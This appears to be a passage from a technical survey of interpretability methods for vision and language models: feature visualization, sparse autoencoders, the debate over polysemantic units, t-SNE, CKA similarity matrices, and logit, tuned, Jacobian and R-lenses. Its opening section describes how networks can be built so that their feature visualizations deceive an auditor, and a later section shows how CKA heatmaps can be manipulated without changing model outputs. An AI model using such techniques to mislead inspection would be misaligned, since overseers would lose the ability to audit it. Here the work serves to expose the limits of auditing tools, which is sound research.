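Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose units respond to one thing in photographs but produce synthetic images of another. For example, one output unit responds to feathers, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because the search for a synthetic image begins with noise. The classifier blocks the signal from the doughnut unit when the input is a photograph, and the signal from the feather unit otherwise.

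Copying this circuit across the last layer of InceptionV1 made it possible to swap images between units or replace them with the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also did this without a classifier, which works because synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. To each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50, they added a term that stays at zero below a threshold no photograph reached. Once the search for an image that activates the unit passes this threshold, it mostly increases the added term. All 512 units gave almost the same image, and the network's accuracy didn't change. An auditor who receives a network from a company therefore can't rely on these images alone.

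Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary network, InceptionV1, by comparing the activations produced by photographs of a class with those produced by the synthetic image for that class. They scaled the similarity score so that two photographs of different classes score 0 and two of the same class score 1. The synthetic images scored roughly 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. In the middle of the network, for example, the activations for a synthetic cat image resembled those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for pizza photographs did.

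Differences in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its edges and colours. Differences in the middle layers matter more, because Olah and colleagues had interpreted units there as detectors of object parts. However, the check covered one network, one visualization method and only the output units.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that an image with the highest activation reveals very little about a function unless we already know a lot about it. A small example shows why. Let two inputs each range from 0 to 1, and compare

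$$f(x,y) = 0.9x + 0.1y, \qquad g(x,y) = 0.1x + 0.9y$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but at (1, 0), $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. The highest and lowest points alone therefore don't show whether the value at (1, 0) is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the images may still be useful in practice. Olah and colleagues had already written that feature visualization would never be enough by itself. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and looking at dataset photographs as well. Other researchers have shown that these photographs can also mislead in a manipulated network. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, MACO images did help people make predictions, which supports a modest role for feature visualization.

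VITAL comes closest to a technical answer because it moves away from activation maximisation, one of the two ways forward that Geirhos and colleagues suggested. But it optimises something close to what their check measures, so a good score on that check would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that only maximises activation.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Some units are hard to interpret even when their images are clear. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 whose images showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

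The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied in small artificial networks. The idea is that a network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction in activation space that overlaps a little with the others. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

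| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Tree | −1 | 0 |

A later unit can detect cats with weights of 0.5 and 0.87. Its weighted sum is 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a tree, and a ReLU turns the negative sums into zero. If a cat and a car appear together, the sum drops to 0.5, so the arrangement works well only when features rarely occur together. Unit 1 responds equally to cats and cars, so an image that maximises it could show either or both.

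Polysemantic units don't prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose there are only two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Unit 1 responds to both, but the directions are at right angles, so there is room for each. Elhage and colleagues, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown superposition in a neural network.

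If superposition is the cause, the thing to visualize is the direction rather than the unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to find these directions. It turns a layer's activations $a$ into a longer list $f$ in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{relu}(W_e a + b), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + c$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the entries:

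$$\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate feature. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would have one entry each for cats, cars and trees. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied the method to language models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to the early layers of InceptionV1, where the autoencoder split some polysemantic units into simpler parts and found detectors for curves at angles that no single unit covered.

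Researchers can display these features with synthetic images or with the inputs that activate them most. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows patches rather than whole photographs, because early-layer features often respond to a single patch and the rest of the photograph is distracting.

However, such a display describes only the autoencoder's approximation of the network. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually reduced the language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, like saliency maps, can give plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

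### The dispute over unreadable units

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour had been largely unnecessary. Cammarata, who had studied InceptionV1's units with Chris Olah and helped make the original case for superposition, now blames problems in InceptionV1's architecture, which made its later layers "overflow", and weak visualization tools, which made those layers look even more confused.

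The main evidence comes from a modified InceptionV1. Almost no units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the last-layer units became easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that units in the small versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one unit for cars, where a large one had separate units for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated features when they run out of units, because the small versions should then have mixed them the most.

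The mixing almost disappeared even though the number of units and the things to recognise stayed the same, which is a serious problem for superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1's last layer. But the result depends on judging what counts as interpretable, and a flexible enough description can make almost any mixture sound coherent.

Cammarata now thinks that the unit for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to a report in *MIT Technology Review* relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). Synthetic images could test this, since V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car should then activate the unit as well.

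Cammarata attributes many other mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a unit gradually starts responding to related inputs during training. A language-model unit that first detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw the unit only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

He extends the argument to current language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he treated each unit's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related ones and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He adds that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing.

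A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of units, and another model used these to predict whether a unit would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. The descriptions also helped agents write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is activation maximisation with readable text instead of noise, and good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the strongest activations.

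It is less informative about weak activations. Bushnaq warned that a network can lose many features with only a small rise in loss, and the same caution applies to the 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same limit on the rise in loss to test 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of units needed rose about twentyfold, so the largest model still leaves a reader with far more to interpret.

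Part of the disagreement comes from looking at a unit's inputs rather than its effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that activates both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the evangelist credited with the fourth Gospel. The unit promotes the word "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic when only its inputs are displayed. Shone and Dunlap judged units by the words they promote and found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

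Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of texts affects how interpretable a model seems, which matters because a main purpose of this research is to anticipate behaviour in untested situations.

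For image classifiers, Cammarata's retrained network is strong evidence that unreadable late units were a fault of particular designs rather than an inevitable result of depth. Single units may still not be the best thing to display. Olah and colleagues found in 2017 that random directions in activation space also often looked meaningful, though less often than single units did, and Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of units matter.

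## Comparing whole layers with projections and similarity matrices

We can treat a layer's activations for one input as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A thousand photographs then give a cloud of a thousand points at each layer. Some displays show how the points in one cloud are arranged, and others show how similar the clouds of two layers are. Neither kind requires individual units to be interpretable.

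### Flattening a layer to two dimensions

To plot points from a 1,000-dimensional space, a program first has to project them onto two dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, called the first principal component, and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. These two directions become the axes of the plot.

The more popular method is t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It tries to keep neighbours together. For each point $x_i$, it turns the distances to all the other points into probabilities:

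$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

Close neighbours get high probabilities and distant points get almost none. The program then scatters the points on a page, computes a second set of probabilities from their positions there, and moves the points until the two sets match as closely as possible. UMAP, a newer related method, also works mainly from neighbours.

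In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016) used t-SNE to project the activations of networks trained to read SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They projected activations for 2,000 test images and measured how often a point's six nearest neighbours in the projection showed the same digit. In the last hidden layer of a fully connected network with four hidden layers, this rate rose from 21% before training to 67% afterwards. The first hidden layer reached only 53%. A convolutional network reached 85% in its last hidden layer.

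In the plots, each digit also formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light on dark. Rauber and colleagues suspected that this difference made the task needlessly hard, so they reduced every image to its edges and trained the networks again. The paired clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points in the fully connected network and 0.65 in the convolutional one. Edge images might help for other reasons too, but the result makes it very unlikely that the clusters were an artefact of t-SNE.

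Other features of such plots are less reliable. On a flat page, at most three points can be equally far apart, so no plot can correctly show ten equally distant classes of digits. t-SNE gives up accuracy in long distances to preserve short ones. It also adjusts $\sigma_i$ to the local density of points, which makes tight and loose clusters look more alike. So the gap between two clusters and the size of each mean little. Rauber and colleagues warn that even the outliers in their plots might not appear if t-SNE started from a different random initialization.

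Clear clusters don't prove that the network learned anything, either. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, the same neighbour score was 89% for the raw pixels and 84% for the last hidden layer of an untrained network.

### Following inputs from layer to layer

A network with a hundred layers needs a hundred t-SNE plots, and their axes don't correspond from one plot to the next. A small change in the data can make t-SNE place a whole cluster elsewhere in the plot. If a cluster moves from left to right between layers 40 and 41, its activations may not have changed at all. Rotating and shifting the plots to align them can't fix this.

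Rauber and colleagues started every layer's projection from the same positions, taken from the projection of the first layer. They had earlier tried starting each projection from the finished one before it, but this biased the sequence, because later projections began from positions that earlier ones had already refined. They drew a line through each image's successive positions and bundled similar lines together. For a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, the clusters hardly moved, and the researchers concluded that the later layers mainly tightened them. The shared starting positions probably account for some of this stability.

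Halnaut, Giot and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Dive into Deep Neural Networks with Flows*, avoid the problem by not using coordinates. At each layer, their program groups images that have similar patterns of LRP relevance across the units. The diagram shows each layer as a column of boxes, one for each group. The size of a box depends on the number of images in the group, and its colours show their true classes. Bands join boxes in neighbouring columns that share images, so a reader can see at which layer the sevens separate from the ones.

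The program has to compare every pair of images at every layer. Halnaut and colleagues ran it on 51 machines with 2.7 terabytes of memory in total, for networks no deeper than VGG16. The bands follow images from group to group, but are easy to misread as showing information passing from one layer to the next.

### Reducing two layers to one number

A similarity matrix replaces the hundred plots with a single heatmap, in which each cell gives the similarity of two layers. The usual measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for this purpose. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers for the same inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Then

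$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as asking which inputs each layer treats as similar, and then comparing the two answers. The layers can therefore have different numbers of units.

Suppose layer A has units for animal and setting, layer B has units for brightness and setting, and the inputs are four photographs:

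| | Cat indoors | Cat outdoors | Dog indoors | Dog outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal (layer A) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Setting (both layers) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Brightness (layer B) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

We get the entries of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ by multiplying each row of layer B by each row of layer A, photograph by photograph, and adding up the products. The two setting rows give 4 and the other three pairs give 0, so the numerator is $4^2 = 16$. Each layer's product with itself has two entries of 4 and zeros elsewhere, so each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{32}$. CKA is therefore 16/32, or 0.5, which seems right for two layers that share one of their two units.

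If the setting unit is ten times as strong in both layers, the numerator becomes 160,000 and the denominator 160,016, so CKA is 0.9999. The layers still have only the setting in common, but CKA is close to 1 because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for the older correlation-based measures.

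### Reading the heatmap

In a heatmap comparing a network's layers with each other, the diagonal is always 1 and the values are symmetric about it. Residual networks also produce a checkerboard pattern because of their architecture. Activations taken just after an addition resemble one another, since they all contain the same running total, but they don't resemble activations taken inside a block.

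A bright cell in the similarity matrix shows that two layers arrange the inputs similarly, but not that one layer's content caused the other's. In a residual network, the residual stream after layer 30 may match the stream after layer 10 only because both still carry what was there at layer 5.

One layer can influence another even when their cell in the matrix is dark. For example, if a unit outputs the absolute value of its input, inputs of −1, 0 and 1 become 1, 0 and 1. The second layer depends entirely on the first, yet the CKA between them is 0. To find out whether one layer affects another, researchers have to change the first and measure the second, as in causal tracing.

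### The bright block in large networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, made these heatmaps for residual networks of up to 164 layers and up to ten times the usual width, trained on CIFAR-10. They saw the checkerboard in small networks, but in very deep or very wide ones a large bright square covered much of the later part of the network, which means that many consecutive layers had almost the same representation. The square also appeared in networks without residual connections. It appeared in smaller networks when they were trained on less data, so it depends on the size of the network relative to its training data.

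Inside the block, the first principal component accounted for most of the variation and was nearly the same from layer to layer. CKA then mostly measures this component, as with the setting unit above. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it, the block almost vanished.

They also tested whether the layers in the block were useful. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations improved little from the start of the block to its end. Deleting residual blocks from the middle stage hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect accuracy in networks without the bright square. The deletions are much better evidence of redundancy than the heatmap.

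Layers outside the square had similar representations across training runs, but the representation inside it was different every time. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this to a small group of images that activated the layers in the block far more strongly than the rest. In one run of a 164-layer network, these images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly but had much less effect on the second.

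Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, without changing the network, erased the block in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. Training networks with a penalty on a dominant first component also removed the block, without lowering accuracy. Their networks were large for their small datasets, and they caution that the results may not carry over to language models.

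### How easily CKA can mislead

A few outliers can push CKA towards 1 if both layers share them, or towards 0 if only one layer has them. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving some of the points, even just one, can make CKA very small. In a test on CIFAR-10 activations, they shifted one class away from the others. CKA between the original and shifted versions dropped to about 0, although the same linear classifier still classified both with over 90% accuracy.

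Davari and colleagues then trained a network to produce chosen heatmaps while keeping its outputs the same. The heatmaps formed crude pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. They also removed the bright block from the heatmaps of wide networks, with accuracy falling by at most 0.6 percentage points. They accept that many of these changes may never occur in ordinary training, but the results show that two networks can behave almost identically and have very different heatmaps.

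In language models, the outliers are often massive activations concentrated in a few dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that in models with large middle-layer activations, such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variation in those layers. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) therefore removes the five most variable dimensions before computing CKA.

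In *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the middle layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 4-billion-parameter one had a CKA of 0.99, yet the models scored 24.5% and 82.9% on a maths test. Masking the massive dimensions changed which layers matched best, and the similarity of the last layers was then only 0.38.

Yang and colleagues also trained the small model to match its activations to the large model's. Its maths score rose from 25% to 46% in ten steps and then collapsed to 11%, while the cosine similarity used as the training objective kept improving. Pairing the layers by CKA instead of by depth didn't prevent the collapse.

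Replacing CKA may not solve the problem. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) proposes a measure that stays near 0.78 under the kind of shifts that make CKA fall. But the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports a comparison in which no measure was consistently best, and finds little research on how these measures relate to what networks do. Similarity matrices are probably most useful for choosing which layers to test. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) uses them to pick layers to merge in thirteen language models.

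### Diffusion tensor imaging of token embeddings

In medicine, diffusion tensor imaging maps how water spreads through brain tissue, and draws an ellipsoid at each point that is longest in the direction of fastest spread. Fabian (2026), in *Visualising Information Flow in Large Language Models via Diffusion Tensor Imaging*, applies the same mathematics to a grid with a column for each token of a sentence and a row for each layer of a model. The program works as follows:

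1. Average all the numbers in a token's vector at each layer, which leaves one number per cell.
2. Rescale each row to run from 0 to 1.
3. Measure how much the values change from token to token and from layer to layer.
4. Smooth the results and draw an ellipse in each cell, on red if the change is mainly between tokens and on blue if it is mainly between layers.

For one newspaper sentence, BERT showed changes between tokens mostly in its first eight layers. GPT-2 showed them mostly in the middle. Fabian also calculates a "utilisation rate" for each layer, the average over tokens of

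$$\frac{J_{xx}}{J_{xx}+J_{yy}}$$

where $J_{xx}$ is the smoothed squared change between tokens and $J_{yy}$ the same between layers. Over a larger collection of texts, the rate in a 24-layer GPT-2 peaked at 55% in layer 13 and was about 2% in the last three layers.

Fabian claims to show information flow but defines it unusually, as any difference between neighbouring values, so identical neighbours have no flow between them. If attention copied everything from one token to the next, the two would become identical and the display would show no flow, although information had just moved. The averaging also hides a great deal, as Fabian acknowledges. For example, the vectors (3, −3) and (−1, 1) both average 0, so they look the same in the display.

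Another problem with the utilisation rate is that it approaches 100% when several layers in a row add nothing, because their rows are identical and $J_{yy}$ is zero. A low rate, which Fabian reads as a sign of redundancy, can equally come from a layer whose values differ a lot from those of the layers around it.

Fabian tested the rates by removing low-scoring layers from GPT-2 and briefly retraining the rest. With 12 layers remaining, the loss on new text was 19.1% worse than the full model's, and with 3 it was 18.7% worse. Fabian takes this as evidence that the removed layers were largely redundant. But if removing nine more layers makes so little difference, the retraining may matter more than the choice of layers. Fabian reports no comparison with layers removed at random.

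## Reading the middle layers of a language model as words

A language model's unembedding matrix turns vectors from the last layer into words. A lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of words for each position in the text. This list is easier to read than a similarity matrix, which can show that two layers treat the same texts as alike but not what either layer represents.

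### The logit lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and skips all the remaining layers:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the normalisation the model applies before unembedding. Logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The usual display is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, and each cell shows the highest-scoring word.

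The logit lens works well near the output because each layer adds to the residual stream, so by the last few layers the stream already contains most of the final vector. Further back, the method relies on a concept having the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix, and earlier layers can store a concept in whatever direction suits the layers that use it. They cite Nora Belrose and colleagues, who found that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours certain words, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

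Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, show what the failure looks like in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, where they work. They asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, so the model had to get from the description to Mars and from Mars to red. In the upper layers, the logit lens gave "Mars" and "red". Below layer 58, it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". (They rescale the model's layers to run from 0 to 100, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through.)

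### The tuned lens

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction called the tuned lens. For each layer, they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ so that the words read from $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

When Gurnee and colleagues compared several lenses, the tuned lens was the best predictor of the model's output at every depth. They object, however, that it skips to the answer. On the planet question, its top word was "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. Training encourages this. Mapping activations about Mars to the word "red" lowers the training error if one usually comes before the other in such sentences, even if the model has not yet computed the colour.

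In the earliest layers, the tuned lens hardly uses the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that $A_\ell$ changed little there, and that without $b_\ell$ the readouts almost matched those of the logit lens. The improvement came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. This doesn't matter for finding how early the output becomes predictable, but it makes the tuned lens a poor way to display intermediate steps.

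### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published a different correction in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also uses one matrix per layer, but the matrix comes from gradients. For a position $t$ in a text, they compute how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ would change the final stream at that position and at every later position $t'$. They then average these Jacobians:

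$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \quad (t' \ge t)$$

Here $z_{t'}$ is the final stream at position $t'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over all such pairs of positions. The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and reads the result as the logit lens would:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{logit lens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The average covers 1,000 ordinary prompts of 128 tokens each. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

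Suppose the stream holds only two numbers and the vocabulary two words, "tea" with the direction (1, 0) and "coffee" with the direction (0, 1). The activation at some middle layer is (3, 1), and the later layers together turn every vector a quarter turn anticlockwise:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

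| | Vector it scores | Score for "tea" | Score for "coffee" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | tea |
| J-lens | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | coffee |

The J-lens is right, because the model is about to output "coffee". At this layer, the direction for "coffee" is (1, 0), which would mean "tea" at the output. Each word in the vocabulary has such a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$.

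The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes what a direction generally disposes the model to say with how the model uses it in that text. Suppose that, in each of ten prompts, a small push along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 and the score of another word by 4. The other word is different each time, such as "eight" in a question about legs or "silk" in a text about weaving. "Spider" comes second in every prompt, but over all ten the average increase is 1 for "spider" and only 0.4 for each of the other words.

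Like the J-lens, SmoothGrad averages gradients, but it averages them over noisy copies of a single photograph, while the J-lens uses the same matrix for every text. Fitting that matrix takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, and reading an activation then requires one extra matrix multiplication. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a J-lens fitted on only ten prompts outperformed the logit and tuned lenses.

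Those tests used six kinds of prompt that required a known intermediate word, such as the country in a question about its capital. The J-lens found the word more reliably than the other lenses on all six. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step factual questions and by more on rhymes, arithmetic and misspelled words. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the result of each step appeared in order at the last position of the prompt: 21 reached first place at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

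### Do these words drive the answer?

A word could appear in a lens without the model using it, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else as it was. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". When they did this while Sonnet 4.5 was completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6, although the prompt named neither animal.

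Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, by a median of 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the intermediate word before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the trivial explanation that the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8".

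In a stricter test, they found the direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this direction into the part that a combination of 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce and the remainder. The first part made up only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

| What they swapped | Answer matched the swap |
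|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The part that J-lens vectors can reproduce | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens amounts held at their original values | 6% |

This is strong evidence that the lens finds directions that matter for this kind of reasoning. It also shows that the lens leaves out most of an activation's variance.

The model can use some of the same information without relying on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word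 can correctly appear in the grid but have no effect on what the model is doing.

Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, had a similarly uneven effect. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification barely changed.

Anthropic invited an outside review of this work, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which found the swaps and the sequence of arithmetic results especially convincing. For the factual questions, it considers whether a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city", without first identifying France. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well at any given layer. They did not in Claude, but they did for some prompts in the reviewer's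 replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, so some apparent two-step answers may involve only one step.

### The noisy first third

The J-lens gave readable words only in part of the network. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into three bands:

| Layers (0 to 100) | What the J-lens shows |
|---|---|
| up to about 38 | mostly noise |
| about 38 to 92 | concepts that persist over several tokens, including intermediate steps |
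| after about 92 | the next token |

Several measurements change at about the same depths. In the middle band, the scores concentrate on a few words, and the top word tends to stay the same from one token to the next. However, these measurements all come from the lens, so the first third of the layers might contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens might fail to detect what is there.

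Gurnee and colleagues found one sign of the boundary that doesn't depend on the lens. They replaced a country's name in ordinary sentences with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. The experiment shows that something changes at this depth, but it doesn't show whether earlier layers contain words that a better lens could read.

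Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical reason to distrust the lens in early layers. They compare the average Jacobian with the slope of the best linear fit, the one that ordinary regression would find between an activation and the average of the final-layer vectors that follow. If activations have a normal distribution, the two are exactly equal. In other cases they can be far apart, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the later layers compute $f(h) = h^3$, whose slope is $3h^2$:

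| Distribution of $h$ | Average slope | Slope of the best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Either −1 or 1, equally often | 3 | 1 |

Even the best linear approximation misses the curvature of $f$. Yan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the open model Qwen3-8B and found them largest in early layers, where the most computation remains. Massive activations probably increase the second kind, since a stream with a few enormous values is far from normally distributed.

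Gurnee and colleagues criticise the tuned lens for relying on correlations, but the equality implies that the J-lens would also be a regression if activations were normally distributed. However, the proof assumes that the later outputs depend on only one activation. In a transformer they also depend on the activations at other positions, and a regression coefficient for one activation can include the effect of another that tends to occur with it. The average Jacobian doesn't have this problem, so the criticism is still partly valid.

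Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the Jacobians' total size. When they refitted the lens using only the largest 20%, the average number of places in the grid where the right intermediate word ranked in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. Keeping only the largest 1% lowered it to 16.5. Much of the gain came from prompts in other languages, and results on two-step factual questions did not improve. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished, but the result suggests that part of the noise comes from the averaging rather than the model.

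### The R-lens

The R-lens uses the same formula and averaging as the J-lens, but in the backward pass it computes the gradients with the relevance rules for normalisation and gated MLPs described earlier. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses, notes that the forward pass is identical for both lenses, so any difference between them must come from the gradients. The developers of the R-lens expected errors to build up as the gradient passes back through more layers, which would explain why the J-lens is worst near the input.

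The R-lens can find relevant words in much earlier layers than the J-lens. On the word "Jordan" in a sentence asking which sport the athlete Michael Jordan plays, the R-lens gave "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens didn't give it until layer 20. (These are layer numbers, not percentages.) On "sushi", the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2 instead of 14. On the misspelling "aganst", its top word at layer 4 was "against", which the J-lens never gave at that position. The R-lens also produced far fewer of the meaningless fragments that fill the early rows of a J-lens grid.

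The relevance rules deliberately alter the gradient, so the R-lens does not measure the exact effect of a small change, and its directions have to be tested separately by ablation. On 30 two-step questions, the developers removed the direction for the intermediate word from the activation at the next-to-last token and measured how far accuracy fell. In nearly every model, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The exceptions were the two smaller models that send each token through only some of their subnetworks, and only when the developers removed the direction from just the first half of the layers.

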